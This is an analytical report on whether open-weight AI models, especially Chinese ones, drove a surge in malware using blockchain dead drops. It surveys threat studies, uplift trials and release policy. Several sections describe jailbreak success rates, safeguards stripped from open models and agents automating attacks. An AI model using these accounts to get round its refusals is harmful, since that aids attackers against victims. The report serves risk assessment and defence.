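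Later editions describe rapid growth in attackers' use of agents. According to CyberInsider, the September edition draws on investigations of attacks, the tracking of known groups and detections on Google's platforms. It describes a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-theft operation in under six hours. In November, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that state-backed and criminal groups were increasingly adopting such systems. Attackers can connect these systems to hosted or open-weight models, so their spread does not show which kind attackers prefer.

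In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says that all attackers' operations have benefited from AI. Defenders can sensibly assume this, but it is not a measurement. If it were true, AI use alone could not explain why some attackers turned to blockchains and others didn't.

### Why 12 in 405 is not a success rate

Studies of malware files do not depend on a provider's records, so they can include code from privately run models. The figure of 12 in 405 comes from Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Because of how the researchers chose and checked the samples, this low figure does not show that AI-written malware nearly always fails.

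The dataset included any malware in which AI was part of the program, its delivery or its branding. Some samples were ordinary cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Among the 393 samples not found on customers' devices, the largest category was code that people had published to demonstrate a technique. Others came from companies testing their own defences. Neither kind was meant to infect victims, so these samples should not count as failed attacks.

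The researchers then looked for the samples on devices running Palo Alto Networks' security software, using records from December 2024 to June 2025. Those records end just before the July models came out and the surge began, so they can't include any sample created later. The 3% figure therefore can't be used to judge how well attackers did with newer models or how often AI-assisted dead drops found victims.

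Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware whose developer probably had help from AI. Unit 42 dates these versions to the first six days of January 2025, before DeepSeek's R1 model came out. Another sample, a fake recipe application, appeared at more than 50 organisations. The security software blocked every sample that customers encountered. Organisations without such protection may have fared worse, and the study omits malware that the company never linked to AI.

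Unit 42 does not break down the 405 samples by AI model, so its results don't help to show which samples involve open-weight models and which involve hosted ones. The results are evidence that public collections contain many AI-linked files that never threatened anyone.

### DeepSeek's traces in 22,331 files

A much larger collection does contain signs of DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the security company Arctic Wolf found 22,331 files that matched its rules for detecting AI involvement in malware. The rules were based on features such as emoji, excessive comments and keys for AI services. More than half of the files that analysts examined by hand had names beginning with "deepseek_".

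That proportion may not hold for the whole collection. The analysts chose 92 files for close study partly because they had distinctive markers of their origin, and a DeepSeek filename is such a marker. The wider collection may also contain false matches, since two rules for detecting emoji in code produced 39% of all matches, and human programmers also use emoji in code.

Even so, the study is the best evidence among these samples that attackers often used a Chinese open-weight model. But it also suggests that they used DeepSeek's online service, which they could have done even if the weights weren't open. Some files contained the citation markers that DeepSeek inserts when it searches the web, and the filenames looked like ones that the model had supplied, so attackers had apparently copied the code without cleaning it up.

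Arctic Wolf Labs says that attackers adopted R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025, causing a sudden jump in malware. Its monthly counts rise from 155 files in February to 1,441 in March. But the counts start after R1 came out, so they can't be compared with earlier levels, and February may be incomplete. Like Chainalysis, the company infers a model's effect largely from timing, although it also found traces of the model in the files.

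The same monthly counts allow a rough test of whether the July 2025 models had an effect. The average was about 1,690 files a month from March to June 2025 and about 1,950 from July 2025 to January 2026, a rise of only 16%. The count peaked at 2,454 in August, the month after those models came out, but fell back to 1,453 by October.

If the July models had caused a general surge in malware development, the number of suspected AI-assisted files would probably have risen more and stayed high for longer. The test is imperfect because newer models may leave fewer of the traces that the rules detect, and the monthly counts omit some files. Attackers could also have used the new models to improve their malware without producing more of it. Still, a 16% rise in suspected AI-assisted files is weak evidence that AI in general caused the 440% rise in blockchain writes.

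### Skill, volume and success

The studies agree that AI makes malware easier to create, but they differ on who benefits. Arctic Wolf Labs emphasises beginners and could connect only 1.4% of its files to known groups or targeted attacks, though an unidentified author may still be skilled. Check Point Research gives a better example of a beginner benefiting in FunkSec, where AI probably let a relatively inexperienced developer produce work above their level. It also quotes the administrator of The Gentlemen, who built a management tool in three days with AI but warned colleagues that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

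Guru and colleagues tested whether skill and risk were related by removing technical skill from each attacker's risk score and comparing skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. More skilled attackers tended to be somewhat more dangerous, but skill was a poor predictor of an account's risk. The highest-risk accounts were the ones that used Claude for hands-on work inside a victim's network.

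This result makes Chainalysis's skill argument more plausible than the exposed files alone did. It doesn't prove the argument, because all the attackers had already used AI, and Guru and colleagues had no comparable group of attackers who worked without it.

Arctic Wolf Labs' collection is about 55 times the size of Unit 42's, mainly because Arctic Wolf Labs searched malware repositories automatically with broad rules. Neither collection's size is an estimate of how much AI-assisted malware exists, because a developer who makes ten slightly different versions of one program can add ten files. Similarly, one busy operator can add many writes to Chainalysis's count.

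Evidence that attackers made more money is more mixed. Cryptocurrency hacks more than doubled in the first half of 2026, but TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) reports that about 4% of them caused 75% of the losses. Total ransomware payments were flat or down in 2025, even though the number of active groups rose by 21%.

AI has helped some attackers succeed on a large scale. Check Point Research describes one person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which both rely on hosted models. The attacker sent 1,088 prompts, and the AI carried out 5,317 commands.

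TRM Labs also rates the adoption of AI across cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100, up from 28 in 2024. The score combines how common AI is in each type of crime, how many stages of the crime involve it and how advanced its use is. The last two can rise after a few striking cases, even if most criminals don't change their methods. Where TRM Labs cannot measure AI use, its experts estimate it, and they also draw on outside evidence such as reports from Google and Anthropic. The score is therefore not an independent check on those reports, and it doesn't separate open-weight models from hosted ones.

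### Why private use is missing from the samples

Attackers who run an open-weight model privately avoid provider monitoring, so investigators mainly learn of it through the attackers' mistakes, such as leaving a folder exposed. Check Point Research found that every operation in its spring digest was discovered through provider monitoring or an attacker's mistake, and that no victim's defences had revealed AI's role.

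Unequal detection rates can distort a sample. Suppose that 100 attackers use hosted models and another 100 run open-weight models privately. If investigators discover 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, they will find 20 hosted users and two private ones, so hosted use will look ten times as common even though the groups are the same size. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so researchers cannot correct for the difference.

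The table shows what each source of evidence can reveal about the two kinds of use.

| Study | Evidence | Use of hosted models | Private use of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research | Forum posts and investigated attacks | Visible when attackers discuss it, make mistakes or alert a provider | Visible when attackers discuss it or make mistakes |
| Guru and colleagues | Accounts that Anthropic banned | Visible for Claude | Not visible |
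| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Gemini activity and investigated attacks | Visible mainly for Gemini | Visible only through evidence outside Google's AI services |
| Unit 42 | Malware files and customers' devices | Not separated from private use | Not separated from hosted use |
| Arctic Wolf Labs | Malware files | Sometimes visible through keys or citation markers | The code may be present, but not a record of where the model ran |
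| TRM Labs | Blockchain data, outside reports and expert judgement | Not separated from private use | Not separated from hosted use |

In its November 2025 report, Google first identified malware that queries an AI model while running. Such malware also makes the use of hosted models more visible, because the file may contain an access key. About 7% of Arctic Wolf Labs' matches involved such keys.

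Attackers' use of hosted models can also go unnoticed. The operators of a tool called Bissa Scanner collected logins for several AI providers from more than 30,000 exposed settings files. An attacker who uses a stolen login looks to the provider like the legitimate customer, but the provider may still have a record of the request that someone can examine later.

For these reasons, the small number of known cases is weak evidence that private use is rare, since investigators would expect to find few cases even if it was common. The forum discussions are better evidence because they do not depend on a provider catching anyone. Some participants tried running their own models and went back to hosted ones. Most ordinary criminals were therefore probably not relying on private models in early 2026, but what state-backed groups were doing remains largely unknown.

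None of these studies uses account records from Moonshot AI, Alibaba or Z.ai, which developed the three July models and host them online. A study like Anthropic's of the accounts these companies have banned could show whether attackers used the hosted models and whether any of those attackers were building blockchain dead drops, though it would miss anyone who had downloaded the weights instead.

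## Tests of what open models can do and what they refuse

Chainalysis's explanation holds only if the Chinese models will write malicious code for anyone who asks and were good enough by mid-2025 to change what attackers could do. Researchers can test both claims without catching an attacker. In tests, similar models had restrictions that were usually easy to get past. The July 2025 models were probably capable enough to help build a dead drop, but so were earlier ones, because the programming is simple.

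### How often the models refuse

Chainalysis wrote that the models "place no restrictions on generating malicious code". Read literally, that describes models whose developers never trained them to refuse, such as the "base" versions that developers sometimes publish. A base version has not had the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and decline some of them, and it takes more work to use. Other models have safeguards that users can get around with little effort, and users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model. Most published tests measure how well the safeguards work in the model as released.

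Soon after the surge began, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). The American models complied with 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95–100% for the DeepSeek models and 5–12% for the American ones on requests about phishing, malware and other restricted uses.

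The testers used a jailbreak to get that result, so these figures show that the restrictions are weak, not that they are absent. The evaluation compares Chinese models with American ones, and the American group included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so it is not a comparison of open models with hosted ones. It did not cover Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder or GLM-4.5, the three models whose release dates fit Chainalysis's description.

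Cisco had found much the same with DeepSeek's original R1 in early 2025. SecurityWeek reported that Cisco's automated jailbreaks worked on R1 for all 50 harmful requests, compared with 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% to 96% for the other models. With only 50 requests, the true success rate against R1 could be as low as about 94%, so at least one other model may have been just as easy to jailbreak. The requests came from a collection that also covers chemical weapons, harassment and misinformation, so the result is not specific to malware.

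Later Chinese models refuse direct requests for harmful help more often. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct request but complied 98–100% of the time once they manipulated it. They used DeepSeek's own online service, so the company's control of that service did not stop the manipulation from working.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model that the operator in the CloudSEK case used. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when nothing in the request is openly malicious.

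A model has little reason to refuse to write a dead-drop contract, because a contract that stores a line of text looks the same whether the text is a server address or a birthday greeting. Refusals are more likely to obstruct other parts of a campaign, such as writing the malware that steals passwords.

Hosted models do not reliably refuse either. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested ten models from four families on eight simple attack tasks. The models rarely refused, even though they identified safety concerns in a separate check. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, all hosted models, wrote the code that was closest to ready for use.

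### Models without their original safeguards

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact. Users can remove that training, so CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

An attacker doesn't need to know how to alter a model, because other people publish altered copies. The security company ThreatDown found 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as free of guardrails. They had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days, an average of about 3,300 each. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because an automated system may download the same file every time it starts. Many people also want such models for fiction or security research. The count is from 2026, so it doesn't show what was available in July 2025.

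Chainalysis's statement is nearly true for an attacker who uses an altered copy. But it would be equally true of an altered American model, and criminals had been trying uncensored models since 2023. Removable safeguards therefore can't explain why a surge would begin in mid-2025, whereas the models' ability was new that July.

### How far open models trailed hosted ones

CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones most in software engineering and cyber tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of these tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, according to NIST. V3.1 came out in August 2025, so it gives a rough idea of what Chinese open models could do when the surge began, although Alibaba had built Qwen3-Coder specifically for programming. In November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a successor to July's Kimi K2. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release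 but trailed the leading American ones.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models from January to September 2025 performed about as well on the institute's internal cyber tests as the best hosted models from 6 to 10 months earlier. For an open model released in July 2025, that means hosted models from roughly September 2024 to January 2025. Attackers could therefore have had this much help from a hosted model at least six months before the surge. If ability were all that mattered, the rise in attacks should have started then. The July models could still have made a difference to attackers who feared monitoring or bans, but in that case the important change was that they could get capable help privately.

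The table shows how the gap has changed. Some of the tests cover only cyber skills and others cover several subjects.

| Open-weight models | Tests | Time behind hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Releases from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five subject areas | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months |
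| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, attacks on simulated networks | just under 7 months |

For comparison, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the end of 2025, used outside data to estimate the general gap at four to eight months. AISI has fewer results from simulated networks than from short tasks, so it considers them weaker evidence. It also warns against using the narrower gap to predict whether open models will soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two hosted models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

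Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, did not match the leading American models in two tests. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. A separate test used 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

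For attackers, the gap may be smaller than these scores suggest. To measure the American models' full ability, the testers used versions with the providers' filters switched off, but the public versions have them on. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the gap at the end of 2026 may be different.

For malware that uses a dead drop, ordinary software engineering matters more than the ability to break into Chrome. In a private CAISI test where models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2's programs passed 41.7% of the hidden checks, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5's. The scores were much closer on a public test of fixing reported bugs, at 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5. Models may have seen the answers to public tests during training, so the private result is probably a better guide to how they handle unfamiliar work.

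Low prices could have attracted attackers to open models even if those models were weaker. AISI put the average cost at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. Those are 2026 prices, though, and NIST reported that in the 2025 evaluation one of the American models cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. It therefore isn't clear that open models were cheaper when the surge began.

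### How hard a dead drop is to build

Most of these tests measure skills that the blockchain part of an attack doesn't require. For that part, the attacker needs only a contract that stores one piece of text, a program to replace the text, and code in the malware to look it up and decode it.

There seems to be no published measurement of how long people take to write a basic storage contract, or of how well different models do it. The nearest comparison may be the easiest of AISI's four levels of cyber task, which people with a technical background can typically solve without much security experience. According to AISI's trends report, the best models in 2025 succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. A basic storage contract is probably easier than most of those tasks.

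Without AI, attackers had solved harder engineering problems than using a blockchain. Raghuprasad describes peer-to-peer malware, in which infected machines pass commands, updates and stolen data to one another, so that defenders have no central server to seize. The criminals behind the banking malware GameOver Zeus had such a network by 2014. To build one, attackers have to write their own system for routing messages between machines that may go offline, whereas a blockchain gives them a reliable network that other people maintain.

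If a modest model can write the contract, the large models of July 2025 did not cross an important threshold for this task. A smaller or older model could have written it, and so could a competent programmer without a model. The July models' abilities would have mattered more for the rest of a campaign, as in Chainalysis's argument about scale.

### Whether AI helps novices

The skill argument would be stronger if AI let people with little experience carry out attacks they otherwise could not. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 157 people from September 2025 to January 2026, in the early months of the surge. Half could use leading hosted models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Both groups attempted three attacks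 from start to finish.

Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that result was not significant either.

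AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", a mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Someone who had never used a smart contract would need this kind of help, so the finding gives the skill argument some support.

Half of the people in the trial who had AI met refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. An open model with its safeguards removed would have avoided this delay, so the trial may understate how much such a model could help a novice. But open models were then several months behind hosted ones in ability, and it is hard to judge whether the lack of refusals or the lower ability matters more.

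The part of the study by Che and colleagues that tested people was smaller but found a clearer benefit. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, with either code from AI models or only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). In a second analysis, the researchers compared the groups task by task and estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would do better than a person without it. The interval, 46% to 72%, included 50%, which would mean no benefit.

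Weaker participants gained the most, closing an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that may be chance, because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

A "novice" in this research may still know a good deal about computers. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a study of whether Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 405B helps attackers. Of its 62 volunteers, 31 counted as novices, but all of them were Meta employees who already knew how to use a Linux command line. The novices' results may not apply to someone who has never written a program.

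A hacking contest in November 2025 suggests that experienced people may gain more from AI agents than beginners do. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, on 36 challenges. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the others. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the advantage fell to 70%, so many of the human-only teams probably made little effort. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. Teams chose whether to use agents, so those that did may have been better to begin with. Still, the pattern is closer to what Chainalysis found on the blockchains, where experienced state groups made most of the new writes.

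Coding agents soon outperformed the participants in the randomised trial, who had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process stalled.

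The second study had no novice participants, so it shows what the agent could do but not how many beginners would manage to use it. It also concerns hosted models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks, which suggests that an open model could give similar help from June 2026, about when Chainalysis's count probably ended. For most of the surge, attackers who relied on open models had weaker ones.

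### Test conditions and real attacks

The simulated company network that Kimi K3 attacked had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI say the model's one complete success shows it can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone gives it access to the network. UNC5342 gets such access by deceiving job applicants, and none of these tests measures how well a model can do that.

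Refusal tests also examine one model at a time, whereas an attacker can try several. The operator whose files Rapid7 recovered switched providers when one model refused. For such an attacker, the refusal rate of the most permissive model available matters more than the average rate.

A completed attack may still earn the attacker nothing. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack that one hacker mostly automated with AI agents. The agents wrote attack code, stole data and negotiated with the victim, so a test that counted completed steps would have scored them highly. But the agents may have made up the Bitcoin address for the ransom, and the attack locked the data permanently, so the victim had little reason to pay.

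Researchers could test Chainalysis's skill argument more directly with a harmless version of the task. They could ask programmers new to smart contracts to store a sentence on a test network and change it every day for a month. One group would have an open model from July 2025, another an older open model, and the third no AI. If all three groups had it working within an afternoon, the July models can't have removed much of a barrier to storing instructions on a blockchain.

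## What the finding adds to the dispute over open models

When the 440% figure appeared, people had already been arguing for several years over whether developers should publish the weights of powerful AI models. Proof that attackers had built dead drops with Kimi K2 would not have settled the dispute, because the attackers might have been able to do the same work with a hosted model, an older open model or a programming manual. In that case, publishing Kimi K2's weights would have done little extra harm.

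### Marginal risk

Researchers call this extra harm marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined it as how much open models raise the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models and older technologies such as web search. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, scams and disinformation, and found that most studies had not clearly measured this difference. They judged the marginal risk to be low for one use in cybersecurity, the automated search for software flaws. They were writing in February 2024, when the best models could do far less than the open models of 2026.

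Kapoor and colleagues divided the assessment of marginal risk into six steps. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the record of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises them. The table applies the steps to blockchain dead drops.

| Step | What is known about blockchain dead drops |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | An attacker uses an open-weight model to build or run a campaign whose malware reads instructions from a blockchain |
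| Risk without open models | About two writes a day before mid-2025, from criminals and at least one state-linked group |
| Existing defences | Detection on devices, seizure of off-chain servers, and refusals by some blockchain access services |
| Evidence of added risk | A match in timing, and one unfinished dead drop by an operator who also used a GLM model |
| Difficulty of defending against the added risk | About the same for each dead drop, because the malware reads the blockchain in the same way |
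| Uncertainty and assumptions | Unknown models, possibly few operators behind many writes, and no data on victims' losses |

The evidence that open models add risk is weak. A contract written by a model is also no harder to block than one written by a person, so any added harm would come mainly from more campaigns taking up more of defenders' time.

The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. That baseline is suitable for measuring what AI as a whole adds to crime, but using it to assess Kimi K2 would include harm that attackers could have done just as easily with Claude Code. The better baseline for deciding whether to release weights is a world that has hosted models and earlier open models but not the new weights.

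The estimated effect of open models depends on what they are compared with. Malicious writes rose by about nine a day. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI accounted for three of the nine, and that without open models attackers would have used hosted ones and still made two of those three. Open models would then have added three writes a day compared with a world without AI, and one compared with a world that had only hosted models. Without the open releases, the rise would have been about 390% instead of 440%.

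Comparing each new model only with earlier open ones can hide a gradual increase in risk. OpenAI's researchers raised this problem in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which assessed the company's own gpt-oss models. They judged that the release added little risk, partly because other open models had similar abilities, but warned that a series of releases could raise the total risk to a high level even if no single one added much. If ten releases each raised some harm by 5% over its previous level, the total increase would be 63%.

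A comparison can also go out of date, because users may weaken a model's safeguards after its release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore proposes explicit triggers for re-evaluating models. It also finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing alternatives, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues called for such research.

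### The case for restricting release

The argument for restriction that is hardest to dispute is that release is permanent. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says "there is no 'undo' function". Kapoor and colleagues explain that a developer can work with download sites to stop further distribution but can't revoke existing copies, which people can share directly. The developer of an open-weight model also can't make anyone install an update, whereas the company behind a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

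The blockchain finding illustrates how late evidence of harm can appear. Chainalysis published its report more than 14 months after Moonshot released Kimi K2. If Chainalysis is right about the cause, Moonshot could by then do nothing about copies attackers had already downloaded, while the provider of a hosted model could still have added filters or closed accounts. This is a reason to test models carefully before release, but it doesn't show that the July 2025 models were dangerous enough to withhold.

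Vitaly Kamluk argues, in Bloomberg's report for Claims Journal, that attackers who have a model's weights gain control over the model and privacy. Control lets them remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes numerous open-weight models that people have altered to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks, and calls the techniques for preventing this immature. Privacy means that no provider sees the attackers' requests, so nobody else gets a warning.

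Both advantages are real, but the count of writes can't show whether attackers used either. Researchers examined exposed files from some operators, and none of those operators is known to have run a model privately.

How much an attacker gains from an open model also depends on who the attacker is, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes taking this into account before a model's release. State groups already knew how to build dead drops, so a model would mostly save them time, while small criminal crews could gain more skill. Since state groups made most of the new blockchain writes, the case for blaming open models rests mainly on the time the models save these groups.

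Open models can also make controls on hosted models less effective. The ASTERIX phishing operator turned to a Kimi model when Claude refused a request. Closing an attacker's account also does less to stop them if they can use another capable model. This would be true even if few attackers have needed a private model so far.

Restricting open models might give defenders more time to prepare for new kinds of attack, even if it can't prevent misuse. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models now match the cyber abilities of hosted ones within a few months, which shortens that time. Dead drops are a poor example of this problem because Guardio had described the method publicly in 2023, well before the July models came out.

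### The case for openness

Supporters of open release can point out that attackers did not need these models to use blockchains. Randall, Hardaker and colleagues, in *The Challenges of Blockchain-Based Naming Systems for Malware Defenders*, list eight malware families that used blockchains to locate their servers years before July 2025. This is good evidence against the claim that AI gave attackers a new ability, but weaker evidence against the claim that it increased the scale of these attacks, since a tool can make an old method much more common.

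Supporters also argue that hosted models are no safeguard. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) disputes that companies can always cut off access to a closed model, because thieves can steal it, employees can leak it and competitors can copy it. Renting a model is simpler, and ThreatDown found that the sellers of some of the most active criminal AI tools rented theirs from mainstream providers. Chainalysis' later report, *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), examines a shadow market that helps Chinese AI companies get around American export controls. An attacker could presumably buy access in a similar way.

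Most of the documented misuse involves hosted models, which supports this argument, though private use is much harder to detect. But the argument depends on hosted models staying easy to misuse. If providers became better at catching attackers, open models would offer something attackers could not get elsewhere, and their marginal risk would rise even if the models did not change.

Defenders benefit from open weights as well. According to Kapoor and colleagues, people who run a model locally can keep sensitive data to themselves, and researchers can do work that the safety measures on closed models would block. A malware analyst might need to examine files from a client's network without sending them to another company, and to work with malicious code that a hosted model refuses to handle. The 440% figure can't be weighed against these benefits, because a count of malicious writes leaves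 out attacks that defenders prevented.

The finding supports the argument about borders most. All three of the July models that fit Chainalysis's description are Chinese, and most of the attributed writes came from groups linked to North Korea and Iran. An American law against releasing weights would not have bound the developers or the attackers, and it might have left American defenders with fewer open models of their own.

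China could restrict releases itself but has not settled on a policy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July 2026 speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. That month, Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported policy analysts' warnings that tighter rules might be imminent. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a possible compromise in which China would encourage open release up to a certain level of ability and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. Such a rule would do little about dead drops, because a modest model can write the contract.

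### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their investigation began in April and drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

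Much of their concern is about dependence. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that an AI model would be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

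The chairmen accept that companies have good reasons to choose these models. In a July letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that the models can be capable, cheaper and easier to customise.

Their cyber argument relies on newer models than those in the Chainalysis report. They cite an American developer's September 2026 finding that the latest open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They add that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They do not name the developer in the foreword, but it may have a commercial interest in the comparison if it competes with cheap open models.

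The chairmen also point to breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool that tests network security and runs on a DeepSeek model. This is more direct evidence than the 440% figure because it links a particular developer's model to actual break-ins. But DeepSeek also offers its models online, so the case counts against open release only if the attacker depended on the published weights.

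No policymaker appears to have cited the 440% figure. Garbarino, for example, had earlier called a Chinese open model's reported ability to match American ones on some cyber tasks "highly alarming", in remarks to CNBC that Slashdot reposted. A measured ability is a better basis for policy than the match in timing that Chainalysis found, but it doesn't show how often attackers use that ability.

The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, evaluating the models systematically, and creating an "AI bill of materials" that lists a product's AI components. The chairmen also want an American initiative to build open-weight models. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of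 Democracies, told Smalley that companies will always put lower costs ahead of security. None of the three companies immediately responded to her request for comment.

The proposals fit a wider American approach. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes procurement limits, technical defences and support for domestic competitors instead of a general ban.

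These policies may reduce American dependence on China, but most would do little about dead drops. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts does not stop a North Korean hacker from downloading one. More American open models could help attackers, who can remove the safeguards from those models too. The EvilTokens phishing service already runs on Meta's Llama. The chairmen's proposals to share threat information and strengthen defences are more relevant, since they could help against attacks that use any model or none.

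### Where action could reduce the harm

Even if an AI model helped to build a dead drop, the malware that uses it still has to reach a device, run there and read the blockchain. Defenders can interfere at each step.

| Point of action | What it could stop | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Release of model weights | Attackers' access to future open models, but not to copies they already have | Less choice, higher prices, less privacy and less outside research |
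| Blockchain access services | Look-ups of known malicious contracts | Small if services refuse only those contracts, large if networks block whole blockchains |
| Software package registries | Infections through malicious packages | Slower updates, including urgent security fixes, and some false alarms |
| Detection on devices | Malware on protected devices, wherever its instructions are stored | The price of the software, monitoring of users and limits on downloads |

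Limits on model release have the most uncertain benefit, because they would help only if open models contributed to the surge and attackers had no good substitute. Narrower measures would have fewer drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that download sites can remove models, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Companies that run open-weight models for customers could also watch for abuse, although customers would lose some privacy. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these companies know which models they are running, so developers could work with them on monitoring. Monitoring might hinder more of the attackers known so far than a ban on release would, since EvilTokens used such a company and the operator in the CloudSEK case probably used an online service too.

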